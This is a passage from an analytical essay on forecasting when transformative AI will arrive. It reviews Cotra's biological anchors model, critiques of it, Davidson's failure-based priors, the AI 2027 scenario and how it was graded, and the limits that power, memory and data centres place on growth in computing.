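where F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of examples needed to train them, with K and α estimated from experiments. H is the *horizon*, the number of seconds of experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word, H might be a second. For running a research project, it might be years.

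Cotra was least sure about the horizon. The median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and about 10³⁸ with long ones. She gave 20% weight to short horizons (up to about a quarter of an hour), 30% to medium ones (up to about twelve days), and 15% to long ones (up to about thirty years).

She used three other anchors. She gave 5% to the computing a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10% to all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave another 10% to an anchor that assumed a system with as few parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

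This gives a probability distribution for the training compute required with the methods of 2020. To turn it into dates, Cotra asked in which year Y

R / A(Y) ≤ S(Y) × E(Y)

where R is the 2020 requirement, A is the improvement in algorithms since then, S is the most anyone would spend on one training run, and E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three. Spending would rise to about a billion dollars by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of a large country's GDP.

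*Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

### Which of Cotra's inputs was wrong?

In 2026 Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card by John Crox that compared its inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had left out the growing length of training runs, and had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. As a result, *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the model's 3.6-fold.

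By Alexander's account, the model has about twelve orders of magnitude to cross. At a steady 3.6-fold a year that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. (Cotra's date is later than the first figure implies because she expected spending to slow down.)

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, which amounts to a gain of about 70% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought a system that nobody had yet built would be harder to improve, but even the original figure would have been too low. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that most of her effort went into the 2020 requirement.

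Cotra's forecast, one of the most careful infrastructure forecasts, was about right on infrastructure but too pessimistic about methods. Simon and Newell had made roughly the opposite mistake by expecting too much from their methods. The size of Cotra's error is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and much of that progress may depend on scale.

Alexander also treats her date as about twenty years too late, based on what other forecasters now expect. Nobody can yet know whether he is right, because no one has built transformative AI.

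### Does the brain tell us anything about the requirement?

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method of forecasting AI from the brain's computation, rather than to any one input. He points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use electricity too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about electricity.

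In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing is required given that knowledge. Only the first has a trend that can be plotted. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so available computing must eventually meet it, but studying the retina can't show when. Yudkowsky had made a forecast from computing trends himself. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level.

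Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation that had commissioned Cotra's report, accepts most of the weaknesses that critics describe in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but still finds the estimates useful as bounds. If people can afford to repeat something like the computing that produced human intelligence, it would be surprising if they still couldn't build a comparable AI, and they might find a much cheaper way first. Cotra's distribution for the computing required covers more than twenty orders of magnitude and lets the requirement fall as algorithms improve, so she did not assume that AI would arrive when computers matched a brain.

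The history of chess supports Yudkowsky's narrower point, since Deep Blue's computing power was a poor guide to how much a better program would need. But he also expected a new approach to invalidate calculations like Cotra's, and Alexander argues that this hasn't happened. AI has improved since 2020 mostly through more computing and steady gains in efficiency, both of which she tried to estimate. Yudkowsky may still be right that her date was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

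### What do sixty years of failure prove?

In 2021 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AI without any estimate of the brain. He imagined someone who knows only that people have been trying to build a general AI for a certain time and have failed. Each failed year should lower that person's estimate of the chance of success in the next. In the simplest version of his model, if the chance in the first year of trying was p, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is

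m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central value for p, the chance of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first year of research, was 1/300, based on how often other ambitious research projects succeed. If research began in 1956, when the field got its name, and had failed for 64 years by 2020, this value gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

But it is doubtful whether 1956 is the right year to start. If no program could have worked on the machines of the time, early failures say little about how hard the problem is on adequate ones. Davidson therefore also considered starting the clock later, when enough computing became available. The table applies his rule with a start in 1956 and in 2015:

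| Chance in the first year | Success by 2036, counting from 1956 | Success by 2036, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 13% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 5% |

The start date matters a lot to an optimist but hardly at all to someone who thought success unlikely from the beginning. Simon and Newell would count as optimists. They could keep most of their original confidence if they blamed the machines for their failure, but would have to give it up if they blamed their ideas.

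Another version of the model counts each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run as one attempt, instead of counting years. Each doubling then contains about 70 attempts. The doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found imply about 2,150 attempts between 1956 and 2010 and another 1,400 in the following ten years. Because so many of the attempts were recent, sixty years of failure seem much less discouraging.

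The choice of which version of the model to use depends on what caused the early failures, which Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about. Someone who blames slow machines will count by computing, while someone who blames missing ideas will prefer to count years or researchers. Davidson makes the consequences of each view clear, but the model provides no way to choose between them.

Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's framework to include the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's newer figures into the model.

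### "AI 2027" and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues, is much easier to check because it describes events month by month. In it, a fictional leading company has AI that writes software better than the best human programmers by March 2027, and far more powerful systems soon afterwards.

The scenario's infrastructure forecast for late 2025 was close. It gave the leading company data centres drawing two gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts. It also had the company training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the largest training run known to Epoch AI. At the recent growth rate, training runs would double in size in about five months.

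Capabilities lagged further behind. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, for mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65%, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028, a year later than predicted. Self-grading can be biased, but they had published the predictions in advance and the result was not flattering.

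Their dates have moved in both directions. Their new model in late 2025 put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead then brought their dates forward. They estimated that the *time horizon* was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Computing trends changed little over those months, so the revisions came mostly from evidence about what the systems could do and from changes to the model.

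The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good records in forecasting tournaments, and its panels expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the tournament forecasters.

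Part of this gap arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. The panel's date is for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures dates above are for programming. But the panel's date also matches earlier forecasts. Muehlhauser reported in 2016 that in a survey of highly cited AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of AI able to do most human jobs was 2050. Cotra's median in 2020 was also 2050, so if the panel is right, her date needs no correction.

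### How much can so few forecasts prove?

These forecasts are less independent of one another than they seem. Vinge's workshop participants relied on Moravec's estimate, and Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec. Muehlhauser suspects that Moravec and Kurzweil also influenced many of the experts who later answered surveys. Alexander, who reviewed Cotra's model favourably except for one input, helped write *AI 2027*, which takes a similar approach.

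Hindsight also affects which forecasts get examined. People still read Moravec and Kurzweil partly because computing kept getting cheaper as they said it would. Someone who predicted in 1985 that computer prices would stop falling would be less likely to have a following now. It is also easy to choose, after the event, the measure of speed or price that makes a prediction look best. The RTX 4090, for example, can do 83 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic or about 660 trillion in 8-bit.

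### Power, memory and buildings

Today's forecasters could still repeat the old mistake of assuming that computing will keep growing as it has, without asking what that growth requires. Electric power is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

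OpenAI's planned 12 gigawatts of capacity could run about 8.6 million H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. If all of them trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their listed speed, they would do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, a training run at the end of 2027 would need almost exactly that much. OpenAI would have to use all its planned capacity to keep one run on trend, leaving none for experiments or customers. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the run would need less power, but power would still be a constraint.

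The more detailed forecasts do take this into account. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each resource would allow by 2030:

| Limiting resource | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

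Power sets the limit because its figure is the smallest. It allows a training run 400 times the size of Grok 4's, which the recent trend would reach in about 2029. All these figures have wide margins of error, and the chip estimate depends more on the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor) than on the supply of processors.

Memory has since become scarce. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had already sold all its memory production for 2026. Two months later its American rival Micron said it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers. A forecast of AI computing based only on processor prices would have missed this shortage, much as Moravec's rule about memory did.

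Building data centres can also cause delays, because a site, a grid connection and transformers can take longer to get than the processors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock that it had nowhere to plug in, and that a shortage of chips was no longer its problem.

Cotra's model has no separate term for any of this. She assumed that money would buy computing at the trend price and that suitable data would not be the main obstacle. So far neither omission has caused much error, since spending and prices have followed her forecast closely. Her central estimate was that training would require about 10¹³ examples. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens already exceed that, but tokens are suitable examples only for short-horizon tasks.

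The simplest forecasts extend the past trend in AI time horizons and leave out infrastructure. They come closest to repeating the early forecasts' omission, because the trend reflects years in which companies could multiply their computing several times over. If limits on power or memory slow that growth, time horizons should grow more slowly too, and the extrapolated dates will be too early even if researchers have all the ideas they need.
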